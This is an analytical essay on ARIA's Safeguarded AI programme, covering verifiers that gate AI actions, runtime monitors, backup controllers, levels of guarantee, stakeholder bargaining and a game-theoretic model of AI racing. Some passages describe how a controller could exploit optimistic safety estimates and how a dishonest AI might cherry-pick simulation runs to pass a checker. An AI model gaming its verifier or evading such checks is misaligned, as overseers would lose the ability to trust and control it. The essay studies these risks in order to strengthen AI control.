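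A runtime *monitor*, unlike the verifier, compares incoming measurements with the world model. If the load went up in 40 of the last 100 minutes, the assumption that p is at most 0.25 would probably be wrong, because that many increases would happen less than once in a thousand times if it were true.

Switching to the backup may not be enough at that point, because the backup's own guarantee depends on the same 0.25. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in their self-driving car example by giving the backup system a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings and a smaller core specification to maintain when the car is outside the conditions its designers planned for. They also point out that simply disabling the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. The islanders' equivalent might be a second backup that disconnects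 the harbour's other equipment too.

### Training a policy that will pass

A controller that the verifier keeps refusing is of little use, so the 2024 thesis includes ways to use the verifier during training.

*Shielding* removes forbidden actions before the learner can try them. In simulation, the ferry controller never gets the option of leaving the load at 7, so it doesn't waste practice on plans that the verifier would reject. Dalrymple was doubtful at first because he wanted a verifier that was sound, fast and differentiable, meaning its result would also show how to improve the policy. He thought that combination might be out of reach for complicated world models. In the August 2024 revision, he asked only that the verifier filter out actions it would reject, which is much easier.

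A likely weakness of a shielded learner is that it has never had to choose between safe and dangerous actions itself, because the shield always did that. If the islanders removed the verifier after training, the controller might propose a load of 7 without any sign that this was unusual. They would need to keep the verifier running or separately prove that the finished controller is safe.

*Counterexample-guided training* trains the controller on failures that the verifier finds. Suppose the controller goes wrong only on the coldest 1 in 1,000 evenings. A simulation of 500 random evenings has about a 60% chance of missing them all. A verifier that looks for failures can find these evenings directly and return them as extra training examples. Dalrymple wanted the verifier to return whole regions of conditions with a meaningful probability, so that training wouldn't focus on isolated points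 that never occur in practice.

This is close to the verified simulator's role in the 2022 design, which was to send the worst runs it could find back to the learner. The simulator probably changed less than any other part of that design between 2022 and 2024.

### How strong the guarantee has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. At level 0 there is no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 are tests, starting with ad hoc ones and ending with automated evaluations that vary conditions at random. At levels 4 and 5, an automated tool hunts for failures, first by watching only the system's outputs and then by also using its internal states. The higher levels are easiest to understand with the cable:

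| Level | What the verifier provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | An estimate that would become exact if the computation ran for ever | Simulate many evenings and count the overloads |
| 7 | The same, with a deliberate search for the worst cases | Also search the possible values of p and find that 0.25 is the worst |
| 8 | An estimate with a known margin of error after a finite computation | If 300 simulated evenings have no overload, the chance is below 1% with 95% confidence |
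| 9 | A limit that the true probability can't exceed, according to the world model | V(4) = 1/729 |
| 10 | A level 9 proof short enough for people to read and check | The argument about averages given above |

They write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. In the first 2024 texts, Dalrymple's proof-search work was entirely at level 9. The August revision widened the range to levels 7 to 9, as he explained at the top. Coherent reasoning on its own would reach only level 6. He also changed his description of the approach's main advantage, from letting people have the satisfaction of a specification "quantitatively verified" to letting them have it "quantified with at least asymptotic correctness".

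An asymptotic estimate approaches the truth as the computation runs longer, but nobody may know how long it has to run to get close. Suppose an action would leave the load at 6, where the chance of an overload is 1.23% if p is 0.25. There's a 29% chance that 100 simulated evenings would include no overload. The estimate would then be zero, and the islanders would allow an action that a level 9 verifier would refuse. More simulations would bring the estimate close to 1.23%, but the ferries would already be charging by then.

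Statisticians know how quickly an estimate from simple counting improves, so the islanders could add a margin of error and reach level 8. This is harder when a neural network has learned to approximate the probabilities, because there may be no formula for its remaining error.

Training can make the errors worse. A level 9 limit can be wrong only by being too pessimistic, but an estimate can also be too optimistic. A controller rewarded for getting its actions approved will tend to find the places where the estimate is too low. Dalrymple's requirement that estimates below level 8 include a search for the worst cases helps with this problem, but the search can miss some of them.

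A checker can still verify how an estimate was produced. Dalrymple proposed "certificates" that record every step of a randomised calculation, along with a check that its random numbers came from a public source that nobody controls. The check prevents a dishonest AI from running the 100 evenings repeatedly and submitting a batch without overloads, though the estimate could still be wrong by chance.

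He loosened the standard for a fair reason: nobody knew whether AI systems would be able to find proofs for realistic systems. Level 7 is better than ordinary testing, and funding both made sense. But it falls below the line for strong guarantees in a paper he had co-written months before. That paper's definition of a guaranteed safe AI system also admits asymptotic guarantees, so "guaranteed" covers systems whose guarantees differ greatly in strength.

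A verifier's level describes only the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues have similar scales for the world model and the specification. At level 0 there is no world model, at level 3 experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model either, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The specification scale ends at level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. A handwritten limit on the cable's load is at level 3.

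The world-modelling objective aimed for levels 2 to 4. At level 2, the model comes from machine learning, and people test whether it gives enough weight to particular existing scientific models. That is much less checking than the audit by teams of humans that Dalrymple called for elsewhere in the thesis. A level 9 proof about a level 2 model may be correct and still give the islanders little information about their cable.

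### From decades to a short horizon

In 2022 the time limit was meant to give the agent a reason to stop, and for the top-level policy it might have been decades. In 2024 it became part of the proof, when Dalrymple asked for policies with "domain-specific, finite-horizon safety guarantees", which cover one kind of work for a fixed period.

The cable shows why a fixed period can be necessary. The earlier proof covered the whole future only because the load could always fall further. Suppose instead that the load can't fall below zero, so that a load of zero either goes up or stays where it is. The load can then never get far from the overload level. If p is always 0.25, the cable will certainly overload eventually, though it might take a very long time, so no proof of safety can cover the whole future.

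A proof that covers a limited time is still possible. V now rises on average only when the load is at zero, and then by at most 1/118,098 a minute. Starting from a load of 4, the chance of an overload in the next 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) is therefore at most 1/729 + 1,000/118,098, or 0.98%, just under the islanders' 1% limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. If it doesn't pass, it shuts down or moves to a safe state. Shorter periods make the proofs easier and limit the damage from a faulty model. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe should meet its specification with at least 99% probability over 100 steps, but that guarantee falls to about 90% over 1,000 steps.

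As with the weekly runs suggested for the 2022 design, a proof for a fixed period doesn't prevent lock-in unless the specification also covers the state at the end of that period. This limitation matters little for ferries, but it would matter for a system that could build infrastructure or make long-term contracts.

The top-level planner disappeared at the same time. In the 2024 design, people choose the tasks when they set up each gatekeeper, and the only thing above the main policy is the small program that switches to the backup. This removes a very powerful component that everyone would have had to trust, but also whatever would have coordinated the parts. For example, if the harbour's desalination plant has its own verified controller, the ferry proof has to include assumptions about the plant's behaviour, and somebody has to notice when the plant changes.

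### What remains of it in 2026

The programme has almost stopped using the word "gatekeeper". In the 2026 thesis, Ammann uses it only when she describes the original thesis and explains that agreement between countries on such a workflow has become less likely. On ARIA's funding page, the word appears only in the description of a closed call.

Several parts of the earlier design remain. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that people certify as one system. This is one possible application, which she hopes to reach as the tools mature. Another is a planning tool whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees. Cybersecurity comes first, and ARIA has cancelled the funding round in which full teams would have built controllers for physical systems.

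As in 2024, the tools for human-AI interaction are meant to alert people when measurements stop matching a model. The storage system has a place for counterexamples, which are used in the next round of proof search. The 2024 plan was to train the policy on them too, but that work ended when the machine-learning award was cancelled.

The larger change is in what is checked. The 2024 verifier could stand between an AI and the grid and decide whether to allow each action. In the 2026 plan, the checker mostly controls which programs and proofs AI agents can add to a store. It is still a gatekeeper in a sense, and its job is easier because a proof about a program can take all night, which would be too long for a decision about a ferry. But it controls less, since an agent whose code must be verified before entering the store may still be able to act on the world in other ways, if people let it.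 The aims of the eight cybersecurity projects that ARIA is funding include containing AI agents, which is closer to the 2024 purpose.

### Too slow, too cautious, or too easy to avoid

Dalrymple acknowledged that most people considered such guarantees impossible or impractical. They expected the method either to fail or to take too long and be worth too little compared with using frontier models directly.

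The complaint about slowness applies more to preparation than to the running system. Finding V may take a lot of computing, but checking an action against it takes one calculation. If a check runs out of time, the simplex design switches to the backup, so the islanders lose some performance but keep the guarantee. This works only if the verifier usually finishes in time. A system that must act every second but needs a minute to check each action would always run on its backup.

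Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people can spread the work of preparation over many systems. Thorough testing has to start again for each new AI, whereas a good specification and good verification tools can be reused, so checking the next system should take much less work. This is convincing for a second ferry controller on the same island, but less so for the next island, which has different cables and needs its own model. Better tools will make that model easier to build, but people would still have to audit it.

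The table of loads contains an example of excessive caution. The verifier refuses any action that leaves the load at 6, because the upper limit on the risk there is 1.23%. If the true chance of a step up is 0.2, the actual risk is 1 in 256, or 0.39%, and the ferries could have charged safely.

If the islanders' records showed that the chance never exceeds 0.2, they could use (1/4)^(10−x) as the certificate and allow the action. So part of the caution comes from knowing little about the cable. The rest comes from the method, since the AI may find only a crude certificate where a sharper one exists.

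Refusing an action can also cause harm. If the backup keeps the ferries in the harbour, a patient may miss an operation on the mainland. Under Dalrymple's harm formula, the missed operation doesn't count as harm if "doing nothing" is defined as running the backup, so the islanders would need a separate requirement that the ferries run.

The most serious objection is that a gatekeeper restrains only the systems that people put behind it. Someone with an equally capable AI and no gatekeeper could still attack the island's grid. The 2024 specifications were not designed to address such attacks, because Dalrymple wanted them to focus on harm "from within the system itself".

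He had a partial answer. According to ARIA, the programme was to demonstrate a much less risky way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. If the most dangerous models were available only in this way, a gatekeeper would protect everyone, including people who didn't know about it. ARIA no longer assumes that access will be restricted like this. Without that restriction, the plan depended on nearly everyone choosing to use gatekeepers, which would take the kind of international agreement that Ammann now thinks less likely to come in time.

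The turn to cybersecurity is partly a response to this problem, because software without exploitable bugs resists an attacker's AI whether or not that AI has a gatekeeper. Dalrymple had told TNW at the launch that this protection has limits too, because people can rule out vulnerabilities only by making assumptions about how much and how fast an attacker can interfere with the physical machine.

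## Stakeholder bargaining

The verifier in the harbour enforces a 1% limit on the chance of an overload, and somebody has to choose that figure. The ferry company might accept 3% if it could run more sailings, while residents, who get their power through the same cable, might insist on 0.1%. In 2022 Dalrymple planned to settle such disagreements with software called the bargaining solver, followed by a vote. The Safeguarded AI programme has since handed most of the problem to social scientists.

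### How a solver would choose

After the elicitors turned each side's wishes into formal preferences, the solver would calculate how much each side gained under each policy that passed the checks. Dalrymple required the chosen policy to be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no alternative is better for one side without being worse for another. There are usually several such policies, and his post gives no rule for choosing between them.

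Suppose the islanders can choose among three charging policies. Both sides measure their gains relative to having no agreement, which is worth 0 to each.

| Policy | Residents' gain | Ferry company's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious charging | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Balanced charging | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Heavy charging | 1 | 3 | 3 |

All three options are Pareto-optimal, so that condition alone doesn't decide between them. One way to choose is the rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which selects the option with the largest product of gains, in this case balanced charging.

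A solver can also offer a lottery between policies, but no lottery here gives a higher product of gains than balanced charging alone. If cautious charging has probability p and balanced charging has the rest, the average gains are 3 + p and 2 − p. Their product is 6 − p − p², which is below 6 for any p above zero. Mixing balanced with heavy charging also lowers the product, and a mixture of cautious and heavy charging reaches at most about 5.04.

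Nash's rule multiplies the gains because they have no natural unit. If the residents reported all their gains as ten times larger, all three products would grow tenfold and balanced charging would still have the largest. A rule that added the gains would rank cautious and balanced charging equally at first, but would put cautious charging well ahead once the residents exaggerated.

A party can still gain by lying in other ways. Suppose the ferry company falsely claims that only heavy charging is useful to it. The largest product now comes from a lottery with a two-thirds chance of heavy charging and a one-third chance of cautious charging. The company's true average gain rises from 2 to about 2.3, while the residents' falls from 3 to 2. Elicitors could help people who are confused about what they want, but they would have trouble with a company that knows what it wants and hides it.

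### Starting points and lotteries

In May 2023 the AI Objectives Institute, which wanted broad public input into the goals of AI systems, published *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, which Dalrymple wrote with three co-authors. The roadmap favoured Nash's bargaining rule and mentioned that Dalrymple had already written code for the two-party case.

His code used a different starting point from the one above. If the two sides failed to agree, a random draw would decide which of them chose the outcome. The residents would choose cautious charging and the company heavy charging, so with a fair draw, failing to agree is worth 2.5 to the residents and 2 to the company. Balanced charging gives the residents 0.5 more than that and the company nothing more, so the product of their gains is zero.

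The best choice is now a lottery with a 7/8 chance of balanced charging and a 1/8 chance of heavy charging. It is worth 2.75 to the residents, slightly less than before, and 2.125 to the company, slightly more than before, although neither side values any of the policies differently. Whoever defines "no agreement" therefore has power over the result, much as a careless choice of "doing nothing" can weaken a safety specification.

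The 2022 post called for a verifiable source of randomness for lotteries. It suggested drand, a public service that publishes random numbers anyone can check. The losing side can then confirm that nobody rigged the draw.

A fair draw may still be hard to accept if it happens only once. If the islanders drew again every evening, each side's gains over a year would average out to roughly what the solver calculated. But in 2022 Dalrymple thought the top-level policy might run for decades. A stakeholder who lost the single draw for such a policy would live with the result for most of a lifetime, and might not care much about the average.

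### Turning wishes into numbers

The solver needs a number for each pair of stakeholder and policy. In the 2023 roadmap, people would tell a program which features of a decision they cared about, and it would suggest a way to measure each one. For fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It would then place some possible outcomes on a line from worst to best, and people would adjust each feature's weight with sliders until the order looked right.

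The first version would leave out the world model and ask people directly about the available actions. The institute hoped to try it on ordinary decisions such as dividing a public budget. Either Kolly or Segerie later recalled that the institute had attempted something, but knew of nothing public.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the whole approach, arguing that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. The residents might refuse to say how many extra sailings would make up for a death, and a slider would force them to answer anyway. The paper also points out that expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. If the ferry company enjoyed seeing a rival's boats stranded, the solver would count that as a gain. The paper proposes instead that the people affected negotiate standards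 that suit the AI system's role.

People who are willing to score policies may still use different scales. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing their scores. It represents each possible policy as a point in a geometric shape, positioned by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. How highly a person ranks a policy then depends on how much of the shape is made up of policies that person likes less. This allows voting methods, such as approval voting, to handle far more policies than a ballot could list.

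### The vote

The stakeholders would approve or reject the solver's choice by a weighted majority vote, or by any other procedure that a weighted majority preferred to voting.

The vote protects people when the numbers representing their preferences are wrong. For example, the residents might see a report on balanced charging and realise that the elicitors had misunderstood them. But the vote gives minorities less protection than the solver does. Under Nash's rule, a policy scores zero if it leaves one side no better off than it would be without an agreement. With three sides and a majority vote, two could keep rejecting fair proposals until the third gave way.

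People may also disagree about the facts. The residents might believe the cable is more fragile than the company says. Dalrymple told Kolly and Segerie that stakeholders could bring their own world models as well as their own goals. In reply to a commenter on the 2022 post, he described a simpler starting arrangement, in which forecasters predict the results of each action and a wider group of stakeholders says how much it values those results. That would stop people from skewing the forecasts to suit their preferences, provided they accepted the forecasters.

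### A call for social scientists

In a 2024 mailing-list post, *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, Jobst Heitzig wrote that the first programme thesis named social choice theory (the study of how groups combine their members' preferences) as one of its methods. Heitzig added that Dalrymple was interested in working with researchers in that field.

In August 2024, Dalrymple moved this work from Machine Learning to Scaffolding and called it sociotechnical integration. The teams were to develop ways for stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, and ways to make go/no-go decisions about releases. They were also to "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions" for training AI systems with several goals.

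Dalrymple's practical reason for including social scientists was that a recipe for building AI systems that provably obey any specification is dangerous if the people affected had no say in the specification. "Suggest" is also weaker than any wording in the 2022 sketch, where the solver selected the policy and people could only accept or reject it.

Dalrymple's call for proposals followed in October 2024. It offered £3.4m to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, starting in March 2025. A further £1m was to fund later studies of the programme's effects on society, with a call expected around late 2026. In its tender notice, ARIA asked which bargaining methods could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals and tolerance of risk.

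The call's examples of bargaining research are close to the old solver. One is to use reinforcement learning to explore the Pareto-optimal policies and find the one that a bargaining rule would choose, without too many rounds of training. For the general question, the call cites *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. The paper starts from the conflicting feedback that people give when chatbots are trained, and argues that social choice theory is well suited to working out how developers should combine it.

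Other questions in the call have little to do with choosing a policy. Dalrymple wanted ways to draw up societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to show how often accidents of different sizes happen. The islanders might accept an accident that kills at least one person once in a thousand years, but one that kills at least a hundred only once in a million years. His harm formula can't express this difference, because it limits only the chance that somebody is harmed. A risk curve would improve the specification, and people could agree on one without scoring every policy.

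### Six projects

ARIA funded the maximum of six teams. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Project and leaders | Subject | Nearest part of the 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: Markus Brill, University of Warwick | Combining conflicting views about acceptable risk | Bargaining solver |
| Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure: Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | Public deliberation that leads to formal specifications | Elicitors and review process |
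| Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society: Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | Better mathematical descriptions of society | World model and requirements |
| Law-following AI: Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | AI systems that obey the law | Requirements |
| AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations: led by Alex Petropoulos at the Centre for Future Generations | Using AI to help govern the organisations that develop it | None |
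| Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification: Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham; Yang Zhang, CISPA Helmholtz Center | Checking an AI system's safety without exposing private information | Proof checking |

ARIA expects the teams to produce deliberation procedures, legal frameworks and mathematics that developers can use directly.

The Warwick project is the one most similar to the 2022 solver. Its team of six, which includes Heitzig, set out to combine people's safety specifications into something a gatekeeper could use. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper the project supported, applies social choice theory to collective consent. This shift to consent fits the programme's own change. The 2022 solver looked for the best compromise among policies, while a safety specification has to separate what people will accept from what they won't.

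*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) shows how the two ideas can be combined. Each stakeholder scores systems by their own measure and has a minimum acceptable score. Sometimes no single system meets everyone's minimum, but a mixture of systems does. The paper's example sends 90% of traffic to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a very robust one.

In the ferry example, suppose balanced charging isn't available and both sides demand an average gain of at least 2. Cautious charging gives the company less than that, as heavy charging does the residents. But a lottery between the two satisfies both sides if it picks cautious charging with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. The paper mainly studies how much information a program has to collect from the stakeholders to find such a mixture, which matters in practice because people won't answer thousands of questions.

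The AI & Democracy Foundation designs deliberative processes for writing specifications and studies how to make AI organisations democratically accountable. Before the grant, *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework of "democracy levels" for AI and described Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. Both consulted members of the public on decisions about a company's general AI systems. A specification for a checker has to be far more exact, so the project's hardest task may be turning the results of deliberation into mathematics without losing what people meant.

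A test in which real stakeholders agreed on limits and a checker then enforced them would be better evidence of whether the 2022 idea can work than any of these papers.

The projects also lost some of their intended users halfway through, when ARIA cancelled the Machine Learning area about six months after they were due to start. The call had listed mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making procedures and philosophical or strategic insights as useful outputs. The theories could, for example, have guided the training of AI in the Machine Learning area, and the procedures were meant for the bylaws of the organisation that would run it. The algorithms can still go into the programme's tools, and AI companies could adopt the procedures voluntarily.

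### The 2026 version

Ammann kept sociotechnical integration, including bargaining, in the 2026 thesis. She wants methods that work when information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is incomplete, as it usually is in real negotiations. In the ferry example, suppose the company's gain from balanced charging could be anything from 1.2 to 2. The product of the gains would then be between 3.6 and 6, so cautious charging, with a product of 4, might be the better compromise.

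Her other concerns are about what happens after agreement. A regulator has to be willing to act on a proof that somebody else produced, and the ferry company may want to show that it meets the limit without revealing its commercial data, which is the subject of the Birmingham project.

Ammann asks, under the heading of stewardship, which institutions can keep the technology accountable and open to challenge, and how to share its benefits widely. The 2024 call had suggested one possible tool, insurance for particular occupations against losing work to automation. Sharing the benefits is now left to institutions once the system is running, whereas in 2022 the solver was supposed to handle it before deployment.

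In 2022 Dalrymple said he wasn't aiming for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Ammann hopes for specifications close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". This is a higher standard than the one Dalrymple set in 2022, though each specification covers much less of life.

### What moved and what was lost

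Bargaining now has a smaller role in the design, and most of what remains is done by the institutions around the AI system, not by the system itself. The £3.4m call is about 6% of the programme's £59m, and only one of the call's six projects is mainly about combining preferences. The people who deliberate now decide what a system must not do, and there is no plan for a program to choose among the policies those limits allow.

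This leaves a gap that the solver was designed to fill. If all three charging policies meet the safety limit, the ferry company can pick heavy charging, because it owns the controller. The residents are safe, but they gain 1 instead of the 3 that balanced charging would have given them. They could try to add a requirement for fair shares to the specification, but they would have to bargain for it without a solver.

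This is probably acceptable for a single harbour. Towns already have councils, regulators and contracts for dividing gains, and most people would trust those more than a program. It would have been much harder to accept for the system Dalrymple had in mind in 2022, because its owners could have ended up with most of the benefits of planet-scale infrastructure.

### Who counts, and for how much

In 2023 Kolly and Segerie criticised the plan for replacing the technical problem of giving an AI the right goals with a political one. They asked who the stakeholders would be, and listed countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies and people not yet born. They also asked how to represent and weight them, and how to measure what each would gain or lose. They hoped that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that testing would expose harmful demands, but they weren't sure this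 would be enough.

In a reply published in the same post, Dalrymple accepted part of the criticism. He thought a fair bargain would make decision-makers more willing to join a coalition. But he added that anyone who imposed such a system would have to say who got strong bargaining power, and he mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities.

A narrow application makes it much easier to decide which stakeholders to include. A ferry controller mostly affects the residents, the passengers, the company and the grid's operators, so nobody has to work out how to represent a religion or people in the distant future. Some cases are still hard, such as a neighbouring island that shares the cable.

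The programme is working on representation, mainly through the deliberation project. How much weight each stakeholder should get is still an open question, and the answer can change the result. If the islanders counted the residents as four separate sides with identical wishes, the three products would become 256, 162 and 3, and cautious charging would win. Replacing weights with a minimum standard for everyone only hides the problem, because a resident who insists on zero risk can block every policy. Somebody still has to decide who gets a veto and how strict a demand can be.

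Measuring gains and losses has become less important. People can agree that the cable may overload at most 1% of the time without working out what a sailing is worth to each of them. They still have to weigh safety against convenience to arrive at 1%, but they can do so through ordinary argument.

Cybersecurity, the programme's first application, needs bargaining less than almost any other field. Companies, governments and customers may argue about the cost of secure software, but hardly any want bugs that criminals can exploit. The programme may therefore finish in 2027 without having tested its bargaining research on people whose interests seriously conflict.

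## Purpose and timetable

In 2022 Dalrymple wanted to build a system that would end the acute risk period by itself. By 2024 he wanted to persuade the world that a safe route to powerful AI existed and could be completed soon enough to be worth waiting for. Neither design was originally meant to secure software. In 2026 Ammann is trying to make society harder to damage, whether or not anyone waits for a safe route.

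### One system to end the danger

Kolly and Segerie use the term "pivotal process" for the work that would end the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The agenda-setting system would help the stakeholders choose one, such as deploying nanobots everywhere or releasing a very persuasive chatbot. Either would give its owners extraordinary power over everyone else, which helps explain why so much of the design concerned who could approve a policy and how long it could run.

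A founding coalition would build and run the system, and Dalrymple hoped that the prospect of a fair bargain would persuade rivals to join. In the annex to the 2023 explanation, he added that decision-makers would also have to believe that even the winner of a race faced a real chance of existential catastrophe. He thought many of them already believed this.

He also expected different AI companies to be good at different components, so a joint programme like the International Space Station seemed a natural way to build the system. A plan to perfect a single model, by contrast, would tend to turn into a Manhattan Project.

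The weakness of this purpose is that most of the protection would have come at the very end. A 90% complete world model might have been useful to scientists, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone else's AI from causing a disaster.

### Persuading the world to wait

By 2024 Dalrymple imagined many verified systems, each built for one task, rather than a single system with this job. Some would eventually defend people against "rogue AIs" that nobody controls, well enough to make it safe to release superhuman AI agents without such limits.

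ARIA couldn't do all that with £59m and four years, so its role was to change what people believed was possible. In ARIA's 2024 announcement, Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, said that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety".

Dalrymple thought the main players in AI could rationally agree to take the safe route together if the world's scientists agreed that it was feasible, that it would lead to an adequate defence against rogue AIs in less than 15 years, and that it would meanwhile yield more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could be worth. He called this his "most aspirational theory of change" and supported it with a small piece of game theory.

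The game has two players, who could be governments or AI companies. Each chooses between a safe path and a mainstream path. On the safe path, a player uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute risk period is over. The players' best choices depend on how they rank the four possible results.

In a *deadlock*, both players would rather race than both hold back, so they have nothing to negotiate.

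In a *prisoner's dilemma*, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the example of building nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them, and a country that gets them first takes 2 from its rival. If both build, each loses 1 and takes nothing. Building therefore gives a country 1 instead of 0 if its rival doesn't build, and −1 instead of −2 if its rival does. So both countries build, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

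A *stag hunt* is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Here, each player does best on the safe path if the other takes it too, and best on the mainstream path if the other races. Neither gains by switching alone once both are on the same path, so they can stay safe together but can also get stuck racing.

### The numbers in the game

Dalrymple scored an accident as 0 and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned as 1. He gave mainstream AI a 50% chance of an accident and a safe design a 0.6% chance. In his model, a player building a safe design beats a mainstream rival only 5% of the time. Losing to a mainstream rival whose AI is aligned scores 0.1. Losing to a safe design lowers a player's score very little, because he assumed its builders would share the benefits.

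The value of the safe path depends on how long it takes and what it yields on the way:

α = α₀ (1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

T is the number of years the safe path takes, and α₀ is the share of unconstrained AI's value that the path yields during those years. After that, the players get the full value. The discount factor γ makes later benefits count for less. Dalrymple based it on the US central bank's interest rate at the time, 5.33%, so a pound in ten years counts as about 59p today. For a ten-year path that yields 16.9% of the full value until it ends, α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

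Suppose two countries are both on that path. Accidents are very unlikely, so each expects about 0.66. A country that switches to mainstream AI wins the race 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves 0.475. The small chance that the other country wins with its safe design adds 0.03. The total is 0.51, which is less than 0.66, so a country does worse by switching alone.

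If both race, each is equally likely to end up with 1 or 0.1, and half the time there is an accident anyway, so each expects 0.275. Dalrymple published these results only for the ten-year path, but his equations also give them for other cases:

| Length of the safe path, and value meanwhile | Both safe | Safe, rival mainstream | Mainstream, rival safe | Both mainstream | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
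| 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Deadlock |
| 20 years, 5% | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |
| 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.28 | Stag hunt |

Dalrymple thought that in 2024 people expected the safe path to take 30 years and yield 3%. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, while the true figures would be 10 years and about 17%. The programme was therefore meant to move people from a deadlock to a stag hunt mostly by changing their expectations.

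Dalrymple's accessible version of the thesis describes his chart in a confusing way. It gives the stag hunt as 14 years or less and 50% of the value or more, which would exclude 13 years and 6%, yet it also places that case inside the stag hunt. The equations show that the boundaries between the games are curves, and the stated ranges are roughly where those curves meet the edges of the chart. The game is a stag hunt whenever α is above about 0.505, which a short path can reach with little of the value, while a long path needs much more of it.

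In the equations, time also matters far more than money. If the safe path takes 13 years or less, the game is a stag hunt even if the path yields nothing in the meantime. A 15-year path would have to yield about 9%, and a 30-year path about 37%. Dalrymple's thresholds of 15 years and 5% are therefore slightly too loose when taken together, since a 5% yield extends the 13-year limit by only about one year.

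### Would anyone accept the deal?

The argument is that the players would accept the safety limits without a worldwide authority to enforce them, because they give up 95% of AI's value only until the acute risk period ends. On the path of 13 years and 6%, they lose about 46% of the total value, and they accept this loss to avoid a 50% chance of losing everything.

This works only for players who put the risk at around 50%. Dalrymple chose that figure as the least confident guess, equally far from certain disaster and certain success, rather than estimating it from evidence. A country that puts the risk at 20% would expect a payoff of 0.79 from switching to mainstream AI and 0.66 from staying on the ten-year path. Below a risk of about 34%, even that path becomes a prisoner's dilemma. His 2023 argument for the coalition had the same requirement, since it assumed that decision-makers feared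 what would happen if they won.

The result also depends on how patient the players are. Dalrymple drew a separate chart with a discount rate of 1%, a rate meant for the distant future. At that rate, the ten-year path is a stag hunt for any accident risk between about 9% and 90%. Above 90%, each player would choose the safe path whatever the other did. But companies that answer to investors are more likely to use a rate of 5% than 1%.

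Even a stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation. On the ten-year path, a country should choose safety only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will too. On the 13-year path, the one Dalrymple hoped people would believe in, the threshold is about 87%. An agreement would therefore need some way for each side to check on the other, which is one use Dalrymple had in mind for an open proof checker.

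The game also leaves out how one demonstration would change expectations by 17 years. A verified controller for a power grid would be good evidence that such systems are worth money. It would be much weaker evidence that they can defend humanity against a hostile superhuman AI, and the agreement depended on that defence.

In the August 2024 revision, Dalrymple added plans for international cooperation, such as joint workshops, long research visits and working groups to exchange notes. The secret machine-learning organisation was to share information with similar bodies abroad, especially information that would help keep everyone's systems safe. At first he looked mainly to countries whose researchers are exempt from ATAS, the security clearance Britain requires for sensitive subjects. These include the United States but not China. This was a sensible place for a British funder to start, but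 an agreement to wait would have to include rivals.

### Resilience without an agreement

Ammann dropped the plan for an agreement because timely consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned to "accelerating improvements to societal resilience instead". Resilience was already part of the plan in 2024, but Dalrymple then expected verified systems to build it up over the years of waiting. The programme now has to provide it while the race continues.

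Ammann does not explain her judgement about consensus in detail, but the speed of AI progress makes it plausible. People are less likely to agree to a long wait when each year of it means giving up more, and a safe path is of little use if somebody else develops advanced AI before it is finished. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that shorter timelines meant the programme had to make an impact sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical systems. He was also worried because general AI was making more people capable of sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and water systems.

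In the 2024 game, resilience makes accidents less likely for everyone, including countries that race. If it cut the chance of an accident from 50% to 40%, the expected payoff for each of two racing countries would rise from 0.275 to 0.33, without a treaty or trust between them. Partial success also helps, since each system that people secure is one fewer target.

The same improvement makes waiting less attractive. With a 40% accident risk, a country on the 13-year path would expect a payoff of 0.60 from switching and 0.53 from staying, so the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is acceptable if nobody was going to wait anyway, but it means the 2026 purpose can't simply be a first step towards the 2024 one.

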